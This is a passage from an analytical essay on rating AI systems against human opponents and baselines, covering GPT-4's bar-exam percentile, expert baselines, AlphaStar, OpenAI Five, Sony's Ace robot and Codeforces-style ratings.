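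Using volunteers as opponents biases a rating much less than a percentile. Someone who signs up to play a robot may be keener than most people, but if their rating of 1600 is correct, they are as useful an opponent as any other 1600 player. People who choose to play a program on a chess server raise further problems, because they also decide when to play it and when to stop. When opponents have only a skill label, such as "intermediate", any difference between volunteers and other people directly affects the result. The intermediate players who came to Google DeepMind's lab may have been better than the average person with a year's experience, in which case the robot is better than its 55% win rate against them suggests.

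Checks on data quality can make a sample less typical. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected human answers to questions about images, mostly from people hired through the online platform Prolific. The researchers turned away anyone who could not finish the set-up or the session in time, and everyone they kept had failed at most two of eight attention checks. These rules are sensible because random clicking would make people look worse than they are. But the people who remain are probably more careful than the average adult, and the sample leaves out people who never do online studies.

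### What is the percentile a percentile of?

Suppose a game has 10 million registered accounts, 200,000 players with a current rank, and a championship with 100 finalists. A program is worse than 2,000 people, including all the finalists. It is at the 99.98th percentile of registered users, the 99th percentile of ranked players, and the bottom of the list of finalists. Among all adults, its percentile rounds to 100. A company could truthfully report any of these results. Reporting the number of people who are better than the program avoids most of the confusion, because that number is 2,000 for every group except the finalists, who include only 100 of them.

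The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns GPT-4. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 has long been obsolete, but the claim is still a useful case because we can trace where the number came from.

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, which gives half its points for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that OpenAI's technical report cited no source for GPT-4's percentile, though it called its percentiles conservative. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned in a footnote that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting.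 A chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois does put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Repeaters also do much worse. In the state's February 2023 exam, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers. Martínez therefore compared the same score with other groups.

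| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July row comes from an Illinois chart. For the first-time candidates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal curve, took the mean from official data, and worked out the spread for the whole exam from New York's pass rate. The last row then follows by subtraction. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and about 62% score below GPT-4. Of the 69% who pass, GPT-4 is therefore ahead of 62 − 31 = 31, and 31/69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48th, which is the value in its own table for a score of 300.)

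The essay percentile falls furthest because GPT-4's essay score of 140 was just above 135, which is half the pass mark. About three-quarters of the first-time candidates who scored below GPT-4 on the essays also scored below 135, so removing those candidates left few people below it. Changing the comparison group matters most when the system's score is close to the new group's cutoff.

The last row is the natural choice for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, and the row for first-time candidates is the natural choice for comparing it with law graduates. The February row is the hardest to defend, since it mainly describes people who had recently failed. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion.

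The score itself is also in doubt. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result almost exactly (75.6% of answers correct, against 75.7%). But the people who graded the essays had neither an official scoring guide nor training as bar exam graders, and they compared GPT-4's answers with good sample answers whose own scores were unknown. The multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt, rising from the 70th percentile of July candidates with a bare instruction to answer the question to the 95th with a prompt that included worked examples.

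### The best of several attempts

A comparison with experts can also be unfair to the AI system. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight open-ended research tasks for *TasteVal*, which tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and learn from the results. On each task, the model or human described experiments for a fixed AI coding agent to run, with a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The 24 human researchers had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each got 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the expert baseline.

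Taking the best attempt raises the bar by an amount we can calculate. If n experts are drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that all of them fall below the pool's percentile u (written as a fraction) is uⁿ, so the best of them is expected to stand at percentile n/(n + 1). A new expert from the pool has a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating the best attempt so far, since each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to be the best. If experts' results follow a normal curve, we can also calculate how far above the average expert the best one is expected to be.

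| Attempts on the task | Expected percentile of the best | Expected distance above the average expert | Chance that a new expert beats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50th | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 67th | 0.56 standard deviations | 33% |
| 3 | 75th | 0.85 | 25% |
| 5 | 83rd | 1.16 | 17% |
| 24 | 96th | 1.95 | 4% |

With 24 people and eight tasks, an even split would give three attempts per task, so the expert baseline is probably around the 75th percentile of the experts Jaffe and Sherburn could recruit. If all 24 had attempted every task, the baseline would have been far higher, even with the same experts at the same skill level. The baseline's percentile also varies between tasks if some had more attempts than others.

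Beating such a baseline is therefore stronger evidence than beating a typical expert. Jaffe and Sherburn measure this with a compute multiplier, the computing time the expert baseline needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That figure averages six runs per task, so it compares the model's typical run with the humans' best one. The multiplier would presumably have been higher against the median expert. Comparing the best of the model's six runs with a single human attempt would have biased the result in the model's favor.

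The baseline is also a composite of different people's best work on different tasks, and perhaps no individual could match it on all eight. Individuals are the right comparison for judging whether a model could replace a particular researcher, but the composite might be better for judging whether it could replace a team that gives each problem to the most suitable person. Publishing every human attempt would let readers make either comparison.

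### What studies say about their human participants

Readers often can't check any of this. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report human baselines (sets of human results that researchers collect for comparison). They turned the recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 baselines from evaluations of large AI models. They concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and AI reliably. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, list the common faults as small or convenience samples, different questions for the humans and the models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

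Kang and colleagues did a similar audit of 101 papers introducing tests that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it came from. A reader who sees "above human level" in such a paper usually can't find out which humans the AI was compared with, though Kang and colleagues point out that poor documentation doesn't show that the studies were careless.

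*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, and its items on human baselines would suit other fields equally well. Under the standard, developers should describe the people and how they recruited them, give statistics on their performance, explain how they got them to perform at their best, and explain any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Developers who used no human baseline should say why and offer some other point of comparison.

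### Representative adults or experts?

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They want a broad sample to show the full range of human ability, but they limit it to this group because they also want to predict how systems will do in real situations, which call for knowledge that people usually develop in adulthood and through formal education. The participants would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system.

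A system below the median on even one of the framework's ten mental faculties would have a significant weakness. Under the framework, a system above the median on all ten would match the abilities of at least half the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the actual share is larger, but it must still be well under half. A system could outperform most people overall and still fail this test because of one weak faculty.

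A representative sample is wasteful for skills that most adults have never learned. If one adult in 1,000 can match a system, a sample of 1,000 adults will include nobody at that level 37% of the time. Nearly everyone in the sample will lose to the system every time, and those results provide almost no information about its rating. A sample of experts provides much more information for the same money. It is also a more relevant comparison for an employer who wants to know whether a system can do a chemist's work.

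Researchers who compare AI systems with experts have to decide who counts as one. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments, used a separate group of scientists as its human baseline. About 74% had doctorates, 18% had master's degrees and 8% had bachelor's degrees. They answered questions in their own subfields, so that wrong answers would reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than unfamiliarity with the field. This is more careful than most baselines, but a doctorate shows what someone has studied, which is weaker evidence of skill at this task than Reed got by playing against each volunteer.

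A study can get the advantages of both by deliberately recruiting too many experts and then correcting for it in the analysis.

### Reweighting

The correction is a weighted average. If stratum k makes up a share w_k of the target population, and the system's average score against people in that stratum is s_k, its expected score against a randomly chosen member of the population is

S = Σ w_k × s_k

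The table tennis robot won 45% of its matches, but this figure depends on how many people the researchers invited from each level. Suppose a local league consists of 5% beginners, 35% intermediate players and 60% players from the top two levels (these numbers are invented). The robot's expected win rate would be 0.05 × 100% + 0.35 × 55% + 0.60 × 0%, or about 24%. If the comparison group were instead everyone who plays at least once a year, and 85% of them were beginners, 12% intermediate and 3% above that, the expected win rate would be about 92%.

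The second estimate depends almost entirely on seven matches against beginners, who have a weight of 0.85. The robot's true chance of beating a beginner could be as low as 65%, which would reduce the total to about 62%. When one stratum has most of the weight, a study needs most of its matches there, even if the results look one-sided.

Neither figure is a percentile. If all intermediate players were equally good and the robot beat them 55% of the time, it would be better than every one of them. To get a percentile, a researcher has to use the weights to estimate the distribution of human ratings in the target population, then find where the system's rating falls in it.

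With a general sample, the strata are usually demographic groups. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) surveyed 500 Americans from a commercial opt-in panel about how far they attribute minds to things such as animals and machines. The researchers set loose quotas so that the people who answer surveys fastest would not fill the sample, and then weighted the answers by raking. This method adjusts the weights to match the population on one characteristic at a time, and repeats the cycle until all the characteristics match at once. The characteristics were race, age, income, gender, region and education, and the targets came from a US government survey.

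Weighting makes the estimate less precise. If 10 of 100 participants come from a group that makes up half the target population, each of them has to count nine times as much as each of the other 90. The weighted average is then only about as precise as an average from 36 people sampled in the right proportions.

It also corrects only for the six characteristics on the list, which don't include whether someone has learned chess. Raking a sample of online chess players by age and education would therefore not make the sample representative of adults. Weights for a learned skill have to come from data on the skill itself, such as a survey of how many people play and how seriously.

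Romero and colleagues tried to use everyone in the world as the comparison group, with language models adjusting the results of narrower groups. They gave a model a test question, the share of a known group that had answered it correctly, and descriptions of that group and the target population, and asked it to estimate the share of the target population that would answer correctly. Their prompts asked it to allow for age, access to education, forgetting after school, cognitive decline and language. Many people in the world would do badly on a written test for one of these reasons, so an AI system would generally get a higher percentile in the world population than among Burnell and colleagues' educated adults.

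To check the method, Romero and colleagues used the models to predict the results of a whole sample from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when they assumed that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the models' predictions correlated less strongly with the true results (0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup results did (about 0.83). Extrapolating from a known sample to the whole world is a larger step than either of these, and there is no world sample to check it against.

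## How the conditions of play change the rating

FIDE gives chess players separate ratings for standard, rapid and blitz games, because someone who plays well with hours to think may play much worse with three minutes. An AI system's rating also depends on the time limit, as well as on how fast the system may act, how much of the game it sees at once, whether its opponents know they are playing a machine, and how often they have played it before. Human players rarely have to settle these last four conditions. The best evidence comes from two systems that played video games with very large pools of rated players, and from a robot that played table tennis against professionals.

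### How ladders rate players

Competitive video games (esports) rank people on public ladders that anyone with a copy of the game can join. Each player has a matchmaking rating (MMR), which some games show and others hide. New players usually start with a few placement games, which move their MMR in large steps because their strength is still very uncertain. After that, software called a matchmaker pairs them with people of similar MMR. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the standard strategy, based on the assumption that people enjoy close games.

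Most players pay more attention to their tier, such as Bronze, Diamond or Master, than to their matchmaking rating (MMR). Tiers usually cover set shares of the active players, so a tier is a rough percentile on that ladder. Many games also move everyone's rank partway back towards the middle each season, which is one reason ladder scales drift. After a reset, a strong player can be in a low tier for a while, so a system's MMR is better evidence of its strength than its tier.

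The matchmaker pairs players of nearly equal strength, so win rates stay close to 50% at almost every level. This helps researchers because such games reduce the uncertainty in a rating fastest. A system that enters a ladder at the wrong level soon meets people of about its own strength, unless no one on the ladder is that strong.

Matchmakers don't have to pair players by skill. In one Electronic Arts game, Chen and colleagues found that 5.1% of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped playing for at least a week, about twice the rate among players whose recent results were linked to the least quitting. They proposed choosing pairings that keep people playing, which retained more players than skill-based pairing in their simulations. A rating model can still account for opponents' strength under such a rule, but the matchmaker would be choosing opponents partly by who seems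 about to quit, and outsiders might never learn of it.

In team games, the ladder has to infer each person's rating from team results, usually by assuming that the members' skills add up, as TrueSkill does. Many of those results come from teams of strangers. Five friends who have practised together may beat five strangers with higher ratings, so individual ratings are a poor guide to the strength of an organised team.

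### AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and command up to hundreds of units. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and require different strategies. DeepMind built a separate AlphaStar agent for each race. The agents first learned to imitate human games, then trained for 44 days against a league of other agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents.

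*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2019 test in which AlphaStar agents played under anonymous account names on Battle.net, the game's official ladder. The agents met only people who had opted in, as the majority of players had. Those people knew that they might face AlphaStar, but not in which game. The matchmaker chose the opponents, and the agents played on four of the seven maps then in use, because the game's maker had changed the others a few weeks earlier.

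In a test of a half-trained version, the agents lost their anonymity after 50 games, and the researchers stopped while the agents' ratings were still rising. To protect anonymity when testing the final version, they spread the games over several accounts.

They also replaced the ladder's running updates, which need many games to settle, with a maximum-likelihood estimate from each agent's 30 results, using the ladder's formula for the chance of winning. As a check, they applied the same calculation to the last 200 matches of Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO, and got 6,334. Battle.net's average for him was 6,336.

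| AlphaStar agent | Rating (MMR) | Games won | Ranked players it outperformed | Players rated higher, out of about 90,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 99.93% | about 63 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 99.86% | about 126 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 99.76% | about 216 |

The 99.8% figure thus covers agents of quite different strength. Blizzard's formula gives the higher-rated player a Φ(gap/568) chance of winning when both ratings are well established. A 400-point gap gives a 76% chance, which takes only 200 points in chess, so one MMR point equals about half an Elo point. The Protoss agent is rated 440 points above the Zerg agent, so it should win 78% of its games against opponents at the Zerg agent's rating, while the Zerg agent should win about half.

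The Zerg agent's rating is based on only thirty games, so its standard error is about 130 points and its 95% interval runs from roughly 5,580 to 6,090. About 400 ranked players would be above the agent at the low end of that interval and about 110 at the high end. Its percentile would change only from 99.55 to 99.87, because the agent is so close to the top of the list.

### The argument over AlphaStar's speed

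Vinyals and colleagues concede that there is no generally accepted definition of fairness in real-time games between people and computers. The argument over AlphaStar's fairness began with an earlier version, which beat TLO and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. That version did not have to move a camera around the map as people do, and it had looser limits on how often it could act. It also played only one race on one map, and TLO was not using the race he plays professionally. A prototype that did have to use a camera lost a follow-up game to MaNa.

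For the ladder test, DeepMind agreed on stricter conditions with professional players and the game's maker. The agents saw the game through a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. About 110 milliseconds passed between an event on the screen and the agent's response. The agents also chose in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so they could take longer to react to unexpected events.

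The cap of 22 agent actions every five seconds was still generous. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that one agent action can select a unit, give it an ability and pick a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The cap could therefore allow nearly 800 counted actions a minute. In practice the agents were much slower. Playing Terran, AlphaStar averaged 183 effective actions a minute, against 174 for people. In its fastest bursts (the 99.9th percentile) it reached 487, against 671 for people.

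Action counts alone don't show whether a match between a person and a computer is fair, because many of the clicks in a person's fastest bursts achieve little, while a computer can execute a different precise action at every step. AlphaStar could also select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, and it could aim more accurately outside the camera view, though less accurately inside it. TLO found its control excellent but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve, and he thought the game felt fair, though he co-wrote the paper and so isn't a neutral judge. MaNa, who did not co-write it, welcomed the limits and said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

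DeepMind tested agents trained only on human games against the strongest standard built-in opponent used in the study. The agents won 96% of games without the camera restriction and 87% with it, a difference of about 220 points on the chess rating scale.

Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different speed caps and rated them against a fixed set of test agents. Surprisingly, the agent trained with no cap rated 148 points below the one with the standard cap. The paper's internal "Elo" scale is stretched compared with the chess scale, so a 148-point gap means that the capped agent would win about 59% of games between the two. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that the uncapped agent spent its training perfecting its control of individual units and learned fewer strategies. Cutting the standard cap to a quarter lowered the rating by 121 points, and cutting it to a tenth lowered it by 395.

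Speed may still have mattered in the games against people. The agents in these tests had trained under their caps, on one map and only in Protoss against Protoss games, and their test opponents were other programs. Lifting the cap after training might well help an agent against a person.

The ladder results make the December 2018 series look less decisive. The final Protoss agent was rated 61 points below TLO, so the model predicts that he would win 54% of games against it, and 81% against the Zerg agent. These agents had trained for longer and with a better method than the one that beat him 5–0, but under tighter conditions, and this time he would be playing his own race.

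### OpenAI Five in public games

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. OpenAI Five used five copies of the same neural network, one for each player. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. In a blog post the next day, Irpan (2019) pointed out that an Elo-type ranking of professional teams then placed OG only about 11th. He did not think this mattered much, since OpenAI Five had beaten other professional teams and could have improved with more training. But calling OG the world champions suggested a higher rating than the team had at the time.

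The following week OpenAI held a four-day public event called Arena to learn whether people could find a reliable way to beat the system, as they had with the company's earlier one-against-one bot. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams.

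Of the 7,215 wins, 3,140 were games that the human team abandoned, some right after choosing heroes and before play began. OpenAI counted these as wins because its own system never quits. Without them, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* paired the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% win rate, which includes the abandoned games. If every opponent had been equally strong, counting the abandoned games would raise the rating gap from about 795 points to about 890.

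OpenAI Five's opponents varied in strength, so nobody can work out its rating from its overall win rate. If one game in 100 had been against a team as strong as OpenAI Five and the rest against beginners, it would have won 99.5%. A system far stronger than every team it met could have the same win rate.

The 99.4% is the share of games the system won, not a percentile, although the GamesBeat headline treats it as one. Berner and colleagues do the same in one passage, writing that the system defeated 99.4% of human players. The share of teams that never beat it, 99.1%, isn't a percentile either, because a single win in several tries doesn't make a team better than the system. AlphaStar's 99.8% is a percentile, based on comparing its rating with those of 90,000 people.

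The few successful teams were very strong. According to GamesBeat, 115 players played on winning teams, and their average solo rating was 6,500. OpenAI (2019) put the 95th percentile of Dota players at about 5,000.

One team beat the system ten times. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), three other teams won three games in a row, while GamesBeat reports that three teams won three and four teams won two in a row. Neither account quite fits the official totals. If one team took ten of the 42 wins, the other 28 winning teams shared 32, so at most four of them can have won more than once. At the average human win rate, a team would have needed about 1,700 games to win ten, so the best team's chance in each game must have been far higher than average.

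### The choice of heroes

These games differed slightly from the Dota 2 that professionals play. OpenAI Five could handle 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once. It bought items according to simple hand-written rules. The system received the state of the game directly as numbers, so at every step it had all the information that a person would have to click around the map to see. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, though Berner and colleagues could not find reliable figures for Dota professionals.

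The size of the hero pool seems to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25 heroes. According to its 2019 announcement, this brought those heroes to about 5,000 MMR, the 95th percentile, but they were not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match with OG. The system beat OG, the champions, with the smaller pool.

Who picks the heroes also affects the result. In August 2018 an earlier version won two games against a team of players at the 99.95th percentile, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reports that it lost a third game to the same team after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. Later that month, the system lost two games to professional teams with line-ups fixed in advance. It then won all 12 of the games that Berner and colleagues list against professional teams between October 2018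 and April 2019. In some of these the teams chose heroes in turn, and in others the line-ups were fixed or identical. By then the system had much more training, so the table can't separate the effect of the line-ups from that of the extra training.

### Ace and the professionals

Sony's table tennis robot Ace has an arm with eight joints, and cameras around the table that track the ball and its spin. Unlike the Google DeepMind robot, it can serve. In April 2025 it played five elite players and two professionals. Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace won three of the five matches against the elite players. It lost to both professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. In December it played two other professionals and beat one of them.

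Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports a later, longer series. Between February and April 2026, Ace played best-of-three matches against eight people with current or recent world rankings and won at least one match against seven of them. The shares of points in the table come from adding up the published game scores.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date (2026) | Matches Ace won–lost | Points Ace won | External umpires |
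| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagao | 195, women | 17 February | 3–0 | 62% | No |
| Shiomi | 32, women | 26 February | 3–1 | 59% | No |
| Ono | 296, men | 4 March | 0–3 | 37% | No |
| Shiomi, again | 32, women | 18 March | 2–0 | 66% | No |
| Okano | 179, men | 18 March | 2–0 | 77% | No |
| Kihara | 13, women | 25 March | 3–0 | 68% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99, men | 25 March | 1–2 | 55% | Yes |
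| Igarashi | 211, men | 25 March | 1–1 | 52% | Yes |
| Hirano | 5, women | 21 April | 2–0 | 70% | Yes |

Sony describes the sessions without external umpires as internal assessments. Ace won 10 of 14 matches in those sessions and 7 of 10 in the others, so there is no sign that the lack of external umpires favored it. But Nagao, Shiomi and Okano, three of the seven professionals it beat, lost to it only in internal sessions.

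A rating also depends on which sessions a company announces. Sony's April 2026 statement mentioned the three players Ace faced on 25 March, each of whom it had beaten at least once. The statement left out the earlier internal sessions, including one three weeks before, when Ono, the man with the lowest career-best ranking in the table, won all three matches. The fuller account in June included those sessions. A rating based on the April statement alone would have been too high.

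The rankings are also only a rough guide to how strong these players were on the day, because they are career bests. Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki had no world ranking when they played. Hirano's best was 5th in 2017, and she was 31st in April 2026.

Match length also affects the rating scale. Professional singles matches are usually best of five or seven games, and a shorter match gives the weaker side a better chance. Someone who wins 60% of games would win 65% of best-of-three matches and 71% of best-of-seven matches. On the 400-point scale, the same advantage corresponds to about 106 points in best-of-three matches and 156 in best-of-seven matches. Sony describes the matches as following official competition rules, but four of the games in its table ended 11–10. International rules require a two-point lead, so these games seem to have had a sudden-death rule, which probably made little difference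 to the results.

### Two rankings without a common scale

After losing to Ace, Hirano said it had the potential to rank in the top ten among women but was "still around 50th place" among men. She expected that men with better serves or more power could break through its defence.

The women's and men's world rankings come from separate singles events, so no games connect the two rating pools. Adding 300 points to every man's rating would leave every expected score unchanged, so the results fit equally well whether the men's number 50 is rated far above, level with or below the women's number 10.

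Read literally, Hirano's two placings would make those two players equally strong, and no official singles result could confirm or refute that. She may instead have meant that Ace's strength depends on which group it is playing. If it copes well with long rallies and badly with powerful serves, no single rating describes it against both groups.

A player who competes in both pools can connect them, and Ace has now done so on a small scale. It won 13 of 14 matches against the four women, which puts it about 446 points above them, and 4 of 10 against the four men, which puts it about 70 points below them, so the men were about 516 points stronger than the women. The standard error is about 210 points, assuming that players within each group were equally strong and that the matches were independent. The calculation also assumes that Ace was equally strong against both groups, which Hirano doubted.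 A link through one player is fragile for this reason, and a more reliable one would need several players of different styles who had faced both groups.

### New opponents and fixed opponents

All eight professionals were facing Ace for the first time, so its novelty may have helped it, as it seems to have helped DeepMind's robot in its first games. Hirano said that against people she uses the score and their mood to guess what they expect, but she could not read the robot this way.

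Ryuzaki's session looks like a clear case of learning. He lost the first match 11–3, 11–2, then won the next two. Kihara lost all three of her matches but won 4 points in the first, 8 in the second and 22 in the third. But Okano won 10 points in his first match and only 3 in his second, and Igarashi won the first and lost the second. If Sony lists the matches in the order of play, the humans won 38% of the points in the first matches of the nine sessions and 39% in the last ones. So there is little evidence of a general learning effect within a session of two to four matches. Such an effect might appear after weeks of practice, but Shiomi, who came back after 20 days, did worse than the first time.

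That comparison is hard to interpret because Ace may have changed in the meantime. Sony retrained it on shots from the April 2025 matches and from later assessments against professionals. Its engineers also fitted stronger motors, removed more than 4 kilograms from its base, and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. The robot that beat professionals in 2026 therefore differed from the one that lost to them a year earlier, so its ratings need a date, as a person's do, and a version.

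OpenAI Five did not change during Arena. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off its learning, and that teams kept repeating whatever had worked against it. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue its weaknesses. The first human win came after 459 games. If the chance of a human win had been the same throughout, a wait that long would still have happened about 7% of the time, so it is weak evidence that people needed time to learn. One team's ten wins are stronger evidence, although that team may have been very good from the start.

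Four days is also a short time to look for weaknesses. Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy trick that defeats ordinary game bots, which is an achievement given how many people were trying. But we don't know what a professional team could have done with six months of access to the system. Opponents of strong Go programs have since had that kind of access and found ways to beat them consistently.

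Vinyals and colleagues had AlphaStar play anonymously to estimate its strength under roughly constant conditions, and they say that these games don't directly measure how well it would hold up against people who played it repeatedly. Its rating estimates how well it would do against strong players who don't know what they are facing, while OpenAI Five's Arena record measures how often people could beat a known machine when they could try as many times as they liked.

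To measure how a system's rating changes as people get used to playing it, researchers could have each person play a series of games against a frozen version and publish the results by game number. If people's scores rise steadily, the rating from the first games overstates how well the system would do in regular competition. If the scores stay flat, the researchers can pool all the games.

### Knowing that the opponent is a machine

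People may play differently against a machine even if they have never played it before. They may try strange strategies to confuse it, which would probably lower its rating if they worked. They may also give up. In Arena, 44% of OpenAI Five's wins were abandoned games, although some of these had technical or personal causes. If these players had thought they were facing a human team, some would probably have carried on and a few might have won.

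Anonymity removes these effects but isn't always the right choice. A company that wants to know how its system will do against customers who know it is a machine should tell the test opponents what they are facing. Anonymity is also impossible for a robot arm, so Sony's project leaders could only keep the match fair by adjusting the robot. Leistner reports in *Meet ACE* that they aimed for speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, wanted the robot to win through tactics and decision-making, although the company could have built a machine that returned the ball too fast for anyone to react.

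### Time and computing power

In real-time games, computing power affects reaction speed. AlphaStar's 110-millisecond delay included the time its network took to process each observation, so a slower chip would have made it react later. Each agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics chip. If DeepMind had used more hardware than any opponent could afford, the result would have been harder to interpret.

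In turn-based games such as chess, a program can use extra computing to look further ahead, so its rating applies to a particular computer and time per move. Faster games also cause human opponents to make more mistakes, while a program that needs only two seconds to find a good move loses little. The same program will therefore usually get a higher rating in blitz than in slow games against the same people. Slow games are needed to measure how it compares with a person who has an afternoon to think.

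### What a claim has to state

A rating claim should identify the version of the system, its hardware and any limits on its speed or its view of the game. It should also give the rules, time limit, match length, rating pool and date. Readers also need to know whether the opponents knew what they were playing, how much experience they had against it, and how the researchers counted unfinished games. The claim should cover every session, including those that went badly.

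A full statement of one AlphaStar agent's rating might read as follows. The final Zerg agent had a rating of 5,835 on Battle.net's European server in 2019, with a standard error of about 130. This estimate comes from 30 games on four maps, under version 4.9.3 of the game, against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which opponent was the machine. The agent ran on one consumer graphics chip, saw the game through a camera view and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds. About 216 of the server's 90,000 ranked players had higher ratings. Nobody can state a rating for OpenAI Five, because Arena's published results include the ratings of the few players who won but not of the thousands who lost.

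## Problems in place of opponents: contest ratings and item response theory

Testing an AI system against people is slow, and many skills have no rated head-to-head matches. But people often attempt the same problems, and a problem that enough rated people have attempted can take the place of an opponent. Their results show how difficult the problem is, and an AI system's later attempt counts as a win if it solves the problem and a loss if it doesn't.

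Competitive programming does this on a large scale. On Codeforces, the largest contest platform, contestants have about two hours to solve about five problems in each round, and a judging program runs each submission against hidden tests. *FAIR* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models are changing these contests, reports that a Codeforces rating has become the standard measure of how well a model programs.

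Codeforces updates each contestant's Elo-style rating after every round. It also gives each problem a difficulty rating, the rating at which a contestant has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. The expected-score formula then gives the chance that a contestant solves a problem, with the problem's difficulty as the opponent's rating and a solve counted as a win.

Elo's formula can also rate a problem. Suppose 110 contestants rated 1600, 40 rated 2000 and 11 rated 2400 attempt a problem, and 40 people in total solve it. A difficulty of 2000 fits this result, because the formula then predicts 10, 20 and 10 solvers from the three groups, which add up to 40.

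Human opponents can tire, adapt to an unfamiliar player or play differently against a machine. Using problems instead avoids these effects, and a researcher can test a system on hundreds of them in a day. But a problem's difficulty rating reflects the conditions of the contest. The contestants whose results determined the rating had about two hours for several problems and could compile and test their programs before submitting. They were also seeing the problem for the first time, while a model may have trained on its published solution.

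### Item response theory

Exam designers use item response theory to model the probability that a person answers a question (an "item") correctly, given the person's ability and the item's difficulty. In its simplest form, the log odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry model with people on one side and questions on the other, and multiplying ability and difficulty by 400/ln 10 puts them on the chess scale.

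A common extension gives each item a discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Someone 200 points above an item's difficulty normally has a 76% chance of solving it. Doubling the item's discrimination raises that chance to 91%, and halving it lowers the chance to 64%. In the simple model, a person's estimated ability on a given set of items depends only on how many they solve. When discriminations differ, it also depends on which items they solve, because a success on a sharply discriminating item counts for more.

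### A rating from solved and unsolved problems

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used the simple model to rate language models in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. Its 584 problems came from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students, and similar contests. They collected the problems as contests released them, before solutions appeared online. They rated the language models on the Codeforces problems, which have official difficulty ratings, and fitted each language model's rating to its results by maximum likelihood with a normal prior added.

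Suppose a program attempts twelve problems, four each at difficulties of 1600, 2000 and 2400, and solves four, two and one of them. Without a prior, Elo's rule gives it a rating of 2105. With a prior centred on 1500 and a standard deviation of 350, the best estimate satisfies

solved − expected = (r − 1500)/705

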